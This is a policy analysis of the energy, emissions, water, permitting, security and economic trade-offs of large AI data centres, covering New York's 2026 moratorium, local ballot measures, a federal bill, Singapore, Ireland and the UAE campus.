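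The IEA projects that emissions from supplying the world's data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That implies emissions of around 175 million tonnes today, or 0.36 tonnes for each megawatt-hour that data centres use. A gas-powered campus would emit slightly more per megawatt-hour than today's average.

Coal would account for a larger share of data centres' emissions than of their electricity. If it supplies a fifth of their electricity in 2030 and emits about 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it would produce about 180 million tonnes. Gas would supply about 70% more electricity but emit around 136 million tonnes. Emissions could be higher if governments keep old coal plants open to meet demand.

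### When a clean-power contract reduces emissions

Many technology companies report much lower emissions than these because they buy as much clean electricity over a year as they use, a practice called annual matching. Their data centres may still run on electricity from gas or coal, since the clean plant can be in another region or generate at another time.

Suppose the campus draws a constant 800 MW, or 7 TWh a year, and contracts for new solar farms that produce 2,400 MW for eight hours a day and nothing the rest of the time. The solar farms generate as much electricity in a year as the campus uses, so its annual use is 100% matched. But the campus runs on other power plants for 16 hours a day, so only a third of its use is matched hour by hour.

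The effect on emissions depends on what the surplus solar power replaces. During the day, the solar farms send 1,600 MW to the grid, or 4.7 TWh a year. If this replaces gas power, it avoids 1.9 million tonnes of emissions a year, which cancels out the emissions from the gas power the campus uses at night. If the grid already has more solar power than it can use at midday, the surplus avoids no emissions and the campus still causes 1.9 million tonnes a year.

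Under hourly matching, the company must buy clean power for each hour in which it uses electricity, usually from the same grid. Storing the campus's daytime surplus would take at least 12.8 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost about $2.6 billion at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour. Cloudy days would require even more batteries. A mix of wind, solar and batteries is cheaper, and the IEA finds that it can achieve up to 80% hourly matching at about the same cost as annual matching. If gas supplied the remaining 20%, the campus would emit 0.6 million tonnes. Full hourly matching costs more, but Google and Microsoft aim to reach it by 2030.

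A contract also has to lead to clean power that would not otherwise exist. If the campus buys the output of a reactor that would have kept running anyway, the reactor's former customers need power from another source. The table assumes that gas plants meet any extra demand and counts only emissions from burning fuel.

| Supply for the campus | Emissions under annual matching (million tonnes a year) | Actual increase (million tonnes a year) |
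|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Existing reactor that would have run anyway | 0 | 2.8 |
| New or restarted reactor | 0 | 0 |
| New solar, surplus replaces gas | 0 | 0 |
| New solar, surplus replaces other solar | 0 | 1.9 |
| New solar with enough batteries for every hour | 0 | 0 |

By this test, Microsoft's contract for Crane does more for the climate than Amazon's contract for up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which was already running. A contract with an existing reactor can still reduce emissions if it keeps the plant from closing or pays for upgrades that raise its output. That is hard to show in the United States now, because electricity prices are high enough to keep most reactors open.

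Even a new plant may add less clean power than it seems to. If another buyer would have financed the same solar farm, or if the farm takes the last capacity on a power line that a similar project would have used, the contract only changes who claims the clean power. Qingyu Xu and colleagues at Princeton University (2024) modelled such effects in the western United States and found that annual matching had little or no long-run effect on the grid's emissions, while hourly matching with new local plants reduced them.

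Amazon and Meta support a different approach, in which companies buy clean power wherever it replaces the dirtiest plants. A megawatt-hour of solar power saves about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide if it displaces coal, but nothing if it adds to a midday surplus. This is a good reason to choose locations carefully. But the savings depend on estimating what would have happened without the contract, sometimes for 20 years ahead, and companies have an incentive to choose generous estimates. Hourly matching is easier to audit, because meters record both generation and use.

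Most companies report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which allows annual matching. A revision proposed in October 2025 would require hourly matching with power that could reach the buyer. If it is adopted, many companies will report higher emissions without any change in their electricity use.

### Water

Data centres use water directly if they cool their equipment by evaporation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American sites consumed 66 billion litres this way in 2023, or about 0.38 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the reference campus would use 2.6 billion litres a year, as much as roughly 6,000 American homes. Water use varies widely between sites. Closed cooling loops that release heat through dry air coolers need hardly any new water, but they use more electricity on hot days.

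Power plants often use more water than the data centres they supply. The laboratory estimated this indirect use at about 800 billion litres in 2023, twelve times what the data centres used directly, though the total includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs that also serve farms and cities.

| Use | Water consumed (litres per kWh) | For the campus (billion litres a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the data centre, US average | 0.38 | 2.6 |
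| Combined-cycle gas plant with cooling towers | About 0.8 | 5 |
| Nuclear plant with cooling towers | About 2.5 | 18 |
| Wind or solar panels | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

Nuclear power would nearly eliminate the campus's carbon emissions but use more than three times as much water as gas. How much this matters depends on location. A plant beside a large river or the sea may not strain anyone's supply, but in a dry region, even the 2.6 billion litres for cooling the data centre could compete with the needs of homes and farms. National averages can't show where that happens, and many operators don't publish water use for individual sites.

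## Permission to build: moratoria, rationing and conditions

A developer with chips, a grid connection and a power contract still needs permission to build. Most permits come from local planning bodies and state environmental agencies, so these offices influence how much compute a region will have. A government can temporarily refuse all new projects, award a fixed amount of capacity to the best applicants, or approve any project that meets set conditions. Most of the American rules apply to projects above a certain number of megawatts.

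### How a megawatt limit restricts compute

The 1 GW reference campus performs about 2.84 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A 20 MW site with the same chips has a fiftieth of the power, so it performs

C = 2.84 × 10^27 × 20 / 1,000 ≈ 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The Rockefeller Institute of Government, a policy research centre in New York, has compared the thresholds in state moratorium bills. They range from 1 MW to 100 MW, and this is the compute that a site right at each threshold could provide:

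| Threshold | Where it appears | GB300 chips | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | Virginia bill | 420 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8.7 years |
| 5 MW | South Carolina bill | 2,100 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 21 months |
| 20 MW | New York, Maine and federal bills | 8,300 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 159 days |
| 50 MW | New York order, South Dakota bill | 20,800 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 64 days |
| 100 MW | Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin bills | 41,700 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 32 days |

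Most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a site just under New York's 50 MW limit could have trained each of them in about two months.

The conversion from power to compute depends on the chips. With Vera Rubin chips running 8-bit arithmetic at 25% utilisation, 50 MW would provide 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly five times as much. To keep compute per site constant, a legislature would have to cut its limit from 50 MW to about 10 MW when developers adopted the new chips.

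A company can also link several sites, so a limit on each site does not cap the size of a training run. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Ten 49 MW sites have almost half the power of the reference campus, and with no loss of efficiency from linking them, they would perform 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, though some loss is likely.

Many large data centres don't train models. A simple megawatt limit treats a site that streams films or runs a bank's accounts the same as one full of AI chips. This hardly matters to a state worried about its grid, but for a regulator worried about AI, the limit stops many projects that are irrelevant to that concern.

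### New York's order and the stricter bill

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause large data centres statewide. Her Executive Order 62 covers sites that can use 50 MW or more. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the state's environmental department must hold all applications for discretionary permits to build or expand such sites, unless it had found them complete before that date. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

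Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but it ends when another state department finishes an environmental review of the whole industry. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline in the order, while the law firm Anderson Kill reads the order as requiring the final review within 12 months. On either reading, a late review would extend the pause.

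The order leaves developers several ways to proceed. It doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state approval can go ahead. Routine registrations also continue. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can redesign a project to stay below 50 MW.

The legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. It was on its way to Hochul's desk by 2 December, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. The text published by the New York State Senate differs from the order in most of its main terms:

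| | Executive order | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What stops | Discretionary permits from the environmental department | Every new approval from that department, including registrations |
| Length | Until the review is complete | One year |
| Projects that continue | Those with complete applications | Those already under construction |
| Electricity costs | Officials consider a fund for grid upgrades | A separate rate class that pays all its own costs |
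| Renewable power | No set share | A third from 2030, two thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040, for sites of 5 MW or more |
| Host communities | Guidance for negotiating benefits | A public hearing and a compulsory programme of local benefits |

The bill's most ambitious clause would require regulators to make large data centres bear any increase in commodity prices attributable to them. This could make a campus pay for the rise in capacity prices that it causes for other customers. Officials would have to estimate each year what prices would have been without the data centres, and the companies would have good reason to dispute those estimates.

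The bill pauses permits for a year, but the environmental report that should guide later decisions may take 18 months. The department could therefore resume issuing permits six months before it has the report. The executive order avoids this problem by tying the pause to the review.

Assembly member Anna Kelles supports the bill, arguing in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that sites below 50 MW can still do significant economic and environmental harm. However, lowering the threshold from 50 MW to 20 MW would probably affect little of the present demand. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centres in the grid operator's queue, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, an average of 346 MW each. The lower threshold would matter more for future projects, because developers would find it harder to stay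 under.

There is little evidence yet of how the order has affected investment. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion in its headline. The IEA puts the cost of a data centre, including its computers, at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, so $10 billion would buy only 200–250 MW, about 2% of the nearly 12 GW of data centre requests in the state's queue. Either the figure excludes the computers or most of the queue was far from construction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that New York had not attracted the largest data centres before the order, so the state had less to lose than Virginia or Texas would.

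### Maine's veto and the local votes

Maine almost acted before New York, but its governor rejected the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026) reports that the bill would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centres of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027. Because it also covered local agencies, developers could not have avoided it by using only municipal permits, as they can in New York.

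Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April over a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill. The developer planned to spend $550 million and forecast up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. That is about $3.7 million per permanent job. Mills (2026) told legislators she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the project.

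The legislature let the veto stand, and Mills set up an advisory council instead (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). Maine also ended its tax incentives for data centres, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). That change may last longer than the 18-month pause Mills vetoed would have.

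Most restrictions come from cities and counties. By August 2026, at least one local government in most states had moved to pause data centres (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Officials mainly wanted time to write standards, but the resulting differences in local rules make projects slower and more expensive.

On 3 November, voters in 41 local contests decided measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results:

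| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved: full ban | 5 |
| Approved: partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved: six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved: zoning rules | 2 |
| Approved: voters must approve certain projects | 2 |
| Approved: financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Approved: non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected: non-binding statement of support | 7 |
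| Rejected: rezoning or another step towards a project | 6 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of certain developments, including data centres. In Grove City, Ohio, any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres) of water a day now needs voter approval.

These results show strong opposition where data centres had become a local dispute, but they are a poor measure of national opinion. About half of the contests were in Ohio, and measures usually reach a ballot because somebody has organised a campaign. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force.

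Some councils acted soon afterwards. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" although it had no applications to build any. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. In Memphis, home of Colossus 2, the council split 6–6 in October over an 18-month moratorium, then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5.

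### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. Its purpose differs from that of the state measures, since its findings are mostly about the dangers of AI itself, including lost jobs and human extinction. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with only nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill has not become law, and it is separate from Sanders' later bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development directly.

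The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data centre in two ways. One is a site of any size that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The other is a site above 20 MW that either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. The second definition is a much better filter than megawatts alone, since an ordinary rack draws about 10 kW and a GB300 rack draws 132 kW. But it also covers large scientific machines such as the Frontier supercomputer, which uses liquid cooling and can draw more than 20 MW, and the bill has no exemption for research.

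From the day of enactment, nobody could build or upgrade such a site, or continue work already under way. Congress would have to end the moratorium explicitly, after passing laws to ensure that:

- the federal government approves AI products before release
- policies prevent job losses from AI, and the public shares in the wealth it creates
- new data centres don't raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
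- affected communities can reject a project
- data centres receive no subsidies and create union jobs

A bill with this many conditions could last for many years. Some of the conditions are also hard to meet literally. A campus supplied entirely by new solar farms and batteries still causes some emissions during construction, so a court might have to decide what "exacerbate the threat of climate change" means.

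The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. No country appears to have all of these laws, so at first the ban would cover close allies as well as China. The bill's supporters need an export ban of some kind to stop developers from moving projects abroad. But with upgrades banned at home and exports banned almost everywhere, American companies would have hardly any legal buyers for new AI chips, while Huawei could keep selling its own.

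The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and publish quarterly reports on their water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. Although the bill was written partly to prevent an AI catastrophe, it does not require those reports to cover the number of chips, the compute used or the models trained.

### Rationing in Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. In 2022 Singapore began accepting projects again through a competition run by its investment promotion agency, the Economic Development Board, and its digital industry regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority.

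The first contest required a PUE of 1.3 or lower and the highest level of the state's green-building certificate. Applicants also had to show that they would strengthen Singapore's economy and its international data links. Officials received more than 20 proposals for an initial 60 MW, and in July 2023 they awarded about 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. On the reference campus's assumptions, the full 80 MW would provide 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

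A second contest opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW on offer. It lowered the PUE limit to 1.25, which lets the same power supply run about 4% more chips than a PUE of 1.3. New sites must also get at least half of their power from approved low-carbon sources, such as biomethane, hydrogen or solar panels on the building.

The contests let Singapore choose efficient projects, but much of the investment went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,300 MW, counting sites under construction or only planned. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of this investment anyway, but Singapore's pause also contributed. Johor then rejected nearly 30% of the applications it considered over several months in 2024, partly to protect its own water and electricity.

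Ireland rationed data centre capacity through grid connections. From about 2021, EirGrid, the national grid operator, stopped offering new data centre connections around Dublin, where it expected no spare capacity until 2028. The energy regulator's December 2025 policy made connections possible again for projects that bring their own generation or storage. That generation or storage must take part in the electricity market so that the operator can draw on it when power is short.

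New data centres must also meet at least 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, and they have six years to reach that share. For a campus that uses 7 TWh a year, that would be 5.6 TWh. Irish onshore wind farms produce about 28% of their maximum output over a year, so the developer would need

5,600,000 MWh / (8,760 hours × 0.28) ≈ 2,300 MW

That is nearly half of Ireland's onshore wind capacity. A 50 MW site would need about 115 MW, or one or two large wind farms, so the rule strongly favours smaller projects. But the rule relies on annual matching, so a site could still run on gas through a calm week.

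The Dublin restrictions blocked some investment. In 2024, for example, the local council refused Google permission for another data centre in the south of the city, citing a lack of grid capacity and renewable power. But sites that already had contracts kept growing. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, while the restrictions were in force. A government that starts rationing only after signing many contracts may wait years to see any effect on demand.

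### Conditions on federal land and fast permits

In the United States, President Biden signed an order in January 2025 that offered federal land, with conditions attached, for frontier AI data centres meant to open by the end of 2027. President Trump revoked it in July 2025, before any company had built under it, and issued his own.

| | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Data centres able to develop frontier models, on leased federal sites | AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, and their supporting infrastructure |
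| Power | Enough new clean power to match the site's full needs | No clean-power duty; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment all qualify for support |
| Security | Safeguards for the site and its models, and help with government assessments of national security risks | No comparable duties for developers |
| Costs | Developers pay for the site and its power supply, so that consumers' bills don't rise | Loans, grants and tax incentives are available |
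| Permits | Priority for selected sites | Exemptions from environmental review and faster decisions, also for projects on private land |

Dropping the clean-power duty could add 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if a site like the reference campus ran on an efficient gas plant instead. But the January order had a practical weakness, because new reactors could not have opened by 2027. Developers would have had to rely on solar, wind and batteries, or on the few plants already close to completion.

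Changing the security terms affected only a minority of sites, because neither order applied to most data centres. Developers on private land need few federal permits, and the January conditions applied only to those who leased federal sites. The Energy Department could still impose security duties at its four sites by writing them into the leases.

Some researchers would keep the faster permits and restore the security duties. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed "special compute zones" where developers would get quick approvals and help with power in return for protecting their models against theft. The government could base the standard on five security levels that RAND, a research organisation, set out in 2024. The third level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND found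 that companies would need government help and years of further research to reach the fifth level.

This trade could be attractive to developers, since opening the reference campus six months earlier would bring in $5.5 billion of revenue, enough to pay for very expensive security. But a quick permit is worth that much only if permitting is delaying the site. A developer who has to wait five years for a turbine or a power line gains nothing from getting a permit six months sooner. The government would have a stronger offer if it could also provide power, for instance from plants on its own land.

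Security conditions also need enforcement after the building opens. An inspector can check walls, locks and wiring before granting a permit, but whether someone can steal a model may depend on software and staff that change every month. A lease that the government can terminate, or an operating licence that needs renewal, gives officials ongoing influence that a construction permit does not.

### Using building permits to slow AI

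The case for using permits is mainly practical. A government already has the offices, inspectors and courts to stop a building project, but it would have to create most of what it needs to count operations inside a chip. A large site is also hard to hide during construction. Limiting construction affects all uses of compute, including the experiments and inference that a threshold for training runs doesn't cover. A developer also can't avoid a construction ban by relabelling its research.

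A ban on building doesn't affect chips already installed. The five largest AI data centres together have the equivalent of about 4.9 million H100s, which at 35% utilisation could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than 17 hours. Their owners could also replace old chips with better ones on the same power supply. New York's order probably allows this if the work needs no new permit. Developers could also move compute from serving customers to research. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by almost two thirds a year, so capabilities would keep growing even if the number of chips didn't.

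A pause on new permits also takes effect late, because a campus takes about two years to build and sites that already have their permits will open in the meantime. A national ban on new permits in January 2027 would have little effect on available compute before 2029. Sanders' bill would stop work on unfinished sites, which would act sooner but leave companies with half-built campuses that cost them billions of dollars. People who expect the most dangerous advances within two years therefore have little to gain from a pause on permits alone.

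A state or city can't stop a developer from taking a project elsewhere. One who can't build in New York can try Pennsylvania or Ohio, and the location of the chips hardly matters for training. Moving takes time, though, and if enough places refuse, developers may run out of good sites with power. That could slow the industry noticeably, but 40 local votes are far from enough. In PJM, where states share a capacity market, residents of a county that bans data centres may still pay higher electricity bills because of a campus in another state.

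Supporters of these measures also want different things. Boise's mayor cited the city's residents and natural resources, and most local rules address noise, water, land and bills. Jonathan Koomey, an energy-efficiency researcher quoted by Scientific American, treats the question as where to put data centres and how to limit their burden on the community. A developer could satisfy those concerns with dry cooling, quieter fans, its own clean power and generous payments to the town, and still train any AI model.

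A safety regulator might reach the opposite decision on the same site, accepting a noisy campus that only served finished models under outside audit and refusing a quiet one that a company planned to use for automated AI research. Neither New York's order nor the local measures require applicants to state which kind of work they intend to run. Officials could add that question to the application, but they would need audits of the finished site to know whether the answer remained true.

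## Conflicts between security, industrial and environmental goals

A county and an AI regulator can disagree about a data-centre campus because they have different concerns. Two officials who both say they are protecting national security can also disagree about it, because "security" has at least three meanings in this debate.

### Three meanings of security

Officials who want the United States to stay ahead of China favour fast permits, plentiful electricity and strict export controls, so that more chips run at home. Those concerned about theft or attack want vetted staff, strong walls and perhaps air defences, even if the site opens later. Others worry that the models themselves are dangerous, and want the power to delay a release or keep chips idle, whoever owns them.

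In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supports all three aims. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He therefore wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. He would also make developers protect their model weights, and let the government block models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

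In practice, pursuing one of these aims can delay another. If better protection delayed the 1 GW reference campus by six months, the country would go without about 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The delay would be a loss to someone who mainly fears China, but might be a gain to someone who mainly fears the next AI model.

### Four ways to power the same campus

The choice of power supply also affects the industrial and environmental goals. The table compares four options for the reference campus, using the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the energy-rich partner country. Entries marked M rest on measurements, real projects or rules in force, and those marked A are assumed or calculated from assumptions.

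| | Onsite gas now | Firm grid supply later | Flexible grid connection | Partner country (UAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to power | 1–2 years with turbines in hand (A), 3–5 years or more for a new order (M) | 5–10 years if it needs large new lines (M) | 1–2 years where the lines have room (A) | About 19 months from announcement to the first 200 MW of buildings (M), unknown for 1 GW |
| Emissions (million tonnes a year) | 3.5 (A) | 2.5 (A) | 2.5 (A) | 2.8 (A) |
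| Local bills | Little direct effect (A) | Network charges 8.5% lower to 12.5% higher, plus any rise in capacity prices (A) | Smaller rise than with firm supply (A) | None in the US, but UAE electricity demand rises by about 5% (A) |
| Jobs | 2,500 in construction and 250 permanent, plus power plant staff (A) | 2,500 and 250 (A) | 2,500 and 250 (A) | Similar numbers, mostly in the UAE (A) |
| Control over chips and weights | US courts and police can reach the site (M) | Same (M) | Same (M) | Approved buyers need no US licence (M), and the host state controls access to the site (A) |

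The emissions figures are based on 7 TWh of electricity use a year. The figures for the two grid options use the current world average for data centres' emissions per unit of electricity, and the UAE figure is based on efficient gas plants. The UAE also has nuclear and solar power, so actual emissions there could be lower. The job figures are scaled down from Meta's promises for a campus of more than 2 GW in Louisiana.

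A flexible connection does well on almost every row of the table, but only where local lines have spare capacity outside peak hours. Onsite gas emits a million tonnes a year more than grid power. A campus that ran on it for four years while waiting for a grid connection would emit 14 million tonnes. Delaying operation until the campus was connected would avoid those emissions only if the developer didn't build somewhere else instead.

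The UAE has no clear speed advantage over an American site with turbines or a flexible connection. The case for building there depends more on diplomacy and Emirati money.

### Emergency orders for old power plants

The US Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run in an emergency. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has used this authority to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open. The plant is 64 years old, and its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to close it on 31 May 2025.

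In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026: *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The court warned that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent federal interventions and threaten the stability of the energy market (Howland, 2026: *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

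The Energy Department asked the full court to rehear the case and, on 13 November, issued its seventh order for the Campbell coal plant (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). That order runs until 12 February 2027. By 8 December, the appeals court had refused to overturn the ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

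Keeping the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open has cost more than $300 million so far, according to Consumers Energy (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Environmental groups quoted by Daly say the plant costs Midwestern families over $600,000 a day. The two figures agree closely, since about 540 days at that rate comes to $324 million. The plant can produce about 1,400 MW, so it costs roughly $430 per megawatt per day. PJM, where capacity is scarce, paid $325 per megawatt per day in its July auction, although a cap held that price down.

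The benefit is much more disputed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, saying that keeping such plants available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence the region ever needed Campbell to avoid an emergency. To settle this, the department would have to show that the region would have run short without the plant. Showing that it ran during a storm isn't enough, because another plant might have covered the same demand.

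The announcement bases the order on grid reliability and doesn't mention data centres, so Campbell's connection to AI is indirect. Data centres use up the spare capacity that would otherwise let old plants close, and the department says it saved more than 17 GW of coal plants from closing in 2025. Powering the reference campus entirely with coal would cause about 6.3 million tonnes of emissions a year, more than twice as much as with efficient gas.

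Flexible demand might have cost less. Suppose the region is short of power for only about 50 hours a year, as in the earlier example of a flexible campus. Paying 1.4 GW of data centres their full lost rental income to shut down for those hours would cost about $88 million a year, compared with about $219 million a year for Campbell. However, this would require 1.4 GW of data centres in the right place with contracts that oblige them to stop, and Michigan had no such arrangement when the first order arrived.

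### American chips in the Gulf

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a 5 GW data centre campus. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. In return for NVIDIA's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

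This bargain puts two US security goals in conflict. It draws a wealthy country away from Chinese technology, but puts a great deal of computing power under that country's physical control. 5 GW would run about 2.1 million GB300s, the chips used in the reference campus. That is about 105 times the computing power that the Diffusion Framework would have let a capped country such as the UAE buy under its basic quota.

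In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Other buyers in the country still need a licence. The department cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) reports that the country's flagship AI firm plans to become an American company, which would bring it more firmly under US law, although the data centres would remain in the UAE.

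*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the developer had completed two buildings for the first 200 MW by December 2026. They are part of Stargate UAE, a 1 GW first phase that is expected to cost $30 billion. Demand is less certain. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the campus, but it had not signed a lease by September, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (Wall Street Journal, 2026).

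The campus also moves the environmental problem abroad without solving it. At full size, it could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). American households avoid higher electricity bills, but a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a plant emits it.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain also announced plans in 2025 for about 6 GW of data centre capacity by 2034, though Saudi buyers still need US export licences for the chips. While chips are scarce, sending them to the Gulf leaves fewer for American sites. Supporters of these deals can answer that American companies will rent many of the Gulf chips, but OpenAI's lease is still unsigned, so that is not certain.

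### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, saying it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

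Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the destroyed zone, one of its three in the UAE. Each zone consists of one or more separate data centres. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved their work to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. For companies with good backups, the strikes mainly meant a loss of capacity.

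In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing the site of Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Four Reuters sources expect the later phases to be spread across the country instead of built on a single campus. Officials are also considering air defences, underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 says the work is going as planned.

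Spreading out a campus limits what one missile can destroy, but it makes other kinds of security harder. If each site holds a copy of a model, thieves have more places to steal it from. Underground sites are harder for satellites to find, and satellite images are one of the few ways an outside inspector can check compliance with an AI treaty without the host's help. Five sites of 1 GW each would need five grid connections, and a training run across all five would depend on the links between them.

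American sites are farther from such drones, an advantage that electricity prices don't reflect. An advanced 1 GW campus costs $40–50 billion, including its computers. If the yearly chance of losing one in a conflict were 1%, the expected loss would be $400–500 million a year. That is roughly the reference campus's annual electricity bill at $60 per megawatt-hour, so even free power might not make up for the risk.

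### Jobs, tax revenue and GDP

Governments accept many of these drawbacks because they expect an industrial benefit. Construction provides most of the jobs. Virginia's legislative research commission found in 2024 that a typical data centre there employed about 1,500 people at the height of construction and, once it opened, about 50, half of them contractors. Meta promised 5,000 jobs at the peak of construction and 500 permanent ones for its much larger Louisiana campus.

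At Meta's ratio, the reference campus would have about 250 permanent jobs. Its cost of $40–50 billion comes to $160–200 million per job, compared with $3.7 million at the proposed site in Jay, Maine. A government that mainly wants lasting employment could spend its subsidies better elsewhere, even if the campus is a good investment for its owner. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effects on the national labour market have been small and mixed so far.

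Local tax revenue is a stronger argument. According to Virginia's research commission, data centres provided about 31% of all revenue in one county but less than 1% in another. State and local interests can differ. If a county taxes the reference campus's $20 billion of equipment at 1% of its value each year, and that value falls evenly to zero over five years, the county collects $600 million. The sales tax exemption from the earlier example costs the state the full $1.2 billion if the campus would have come without it, and nothing if the campus would have gone elsewhere.

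The effect on the national economy is positive but modest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the United States with and without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman, a Harvard economist, assumed that 75% of this went on imports, which don't add to GDP. The remaining domestic spending is

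1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

which is also his estimate of the total effect. Unemployment was about 0.1 percentage points lower. Adding the stock market boom, which lets shareholders spend more, doubles the effect on GDP to 0.6%.

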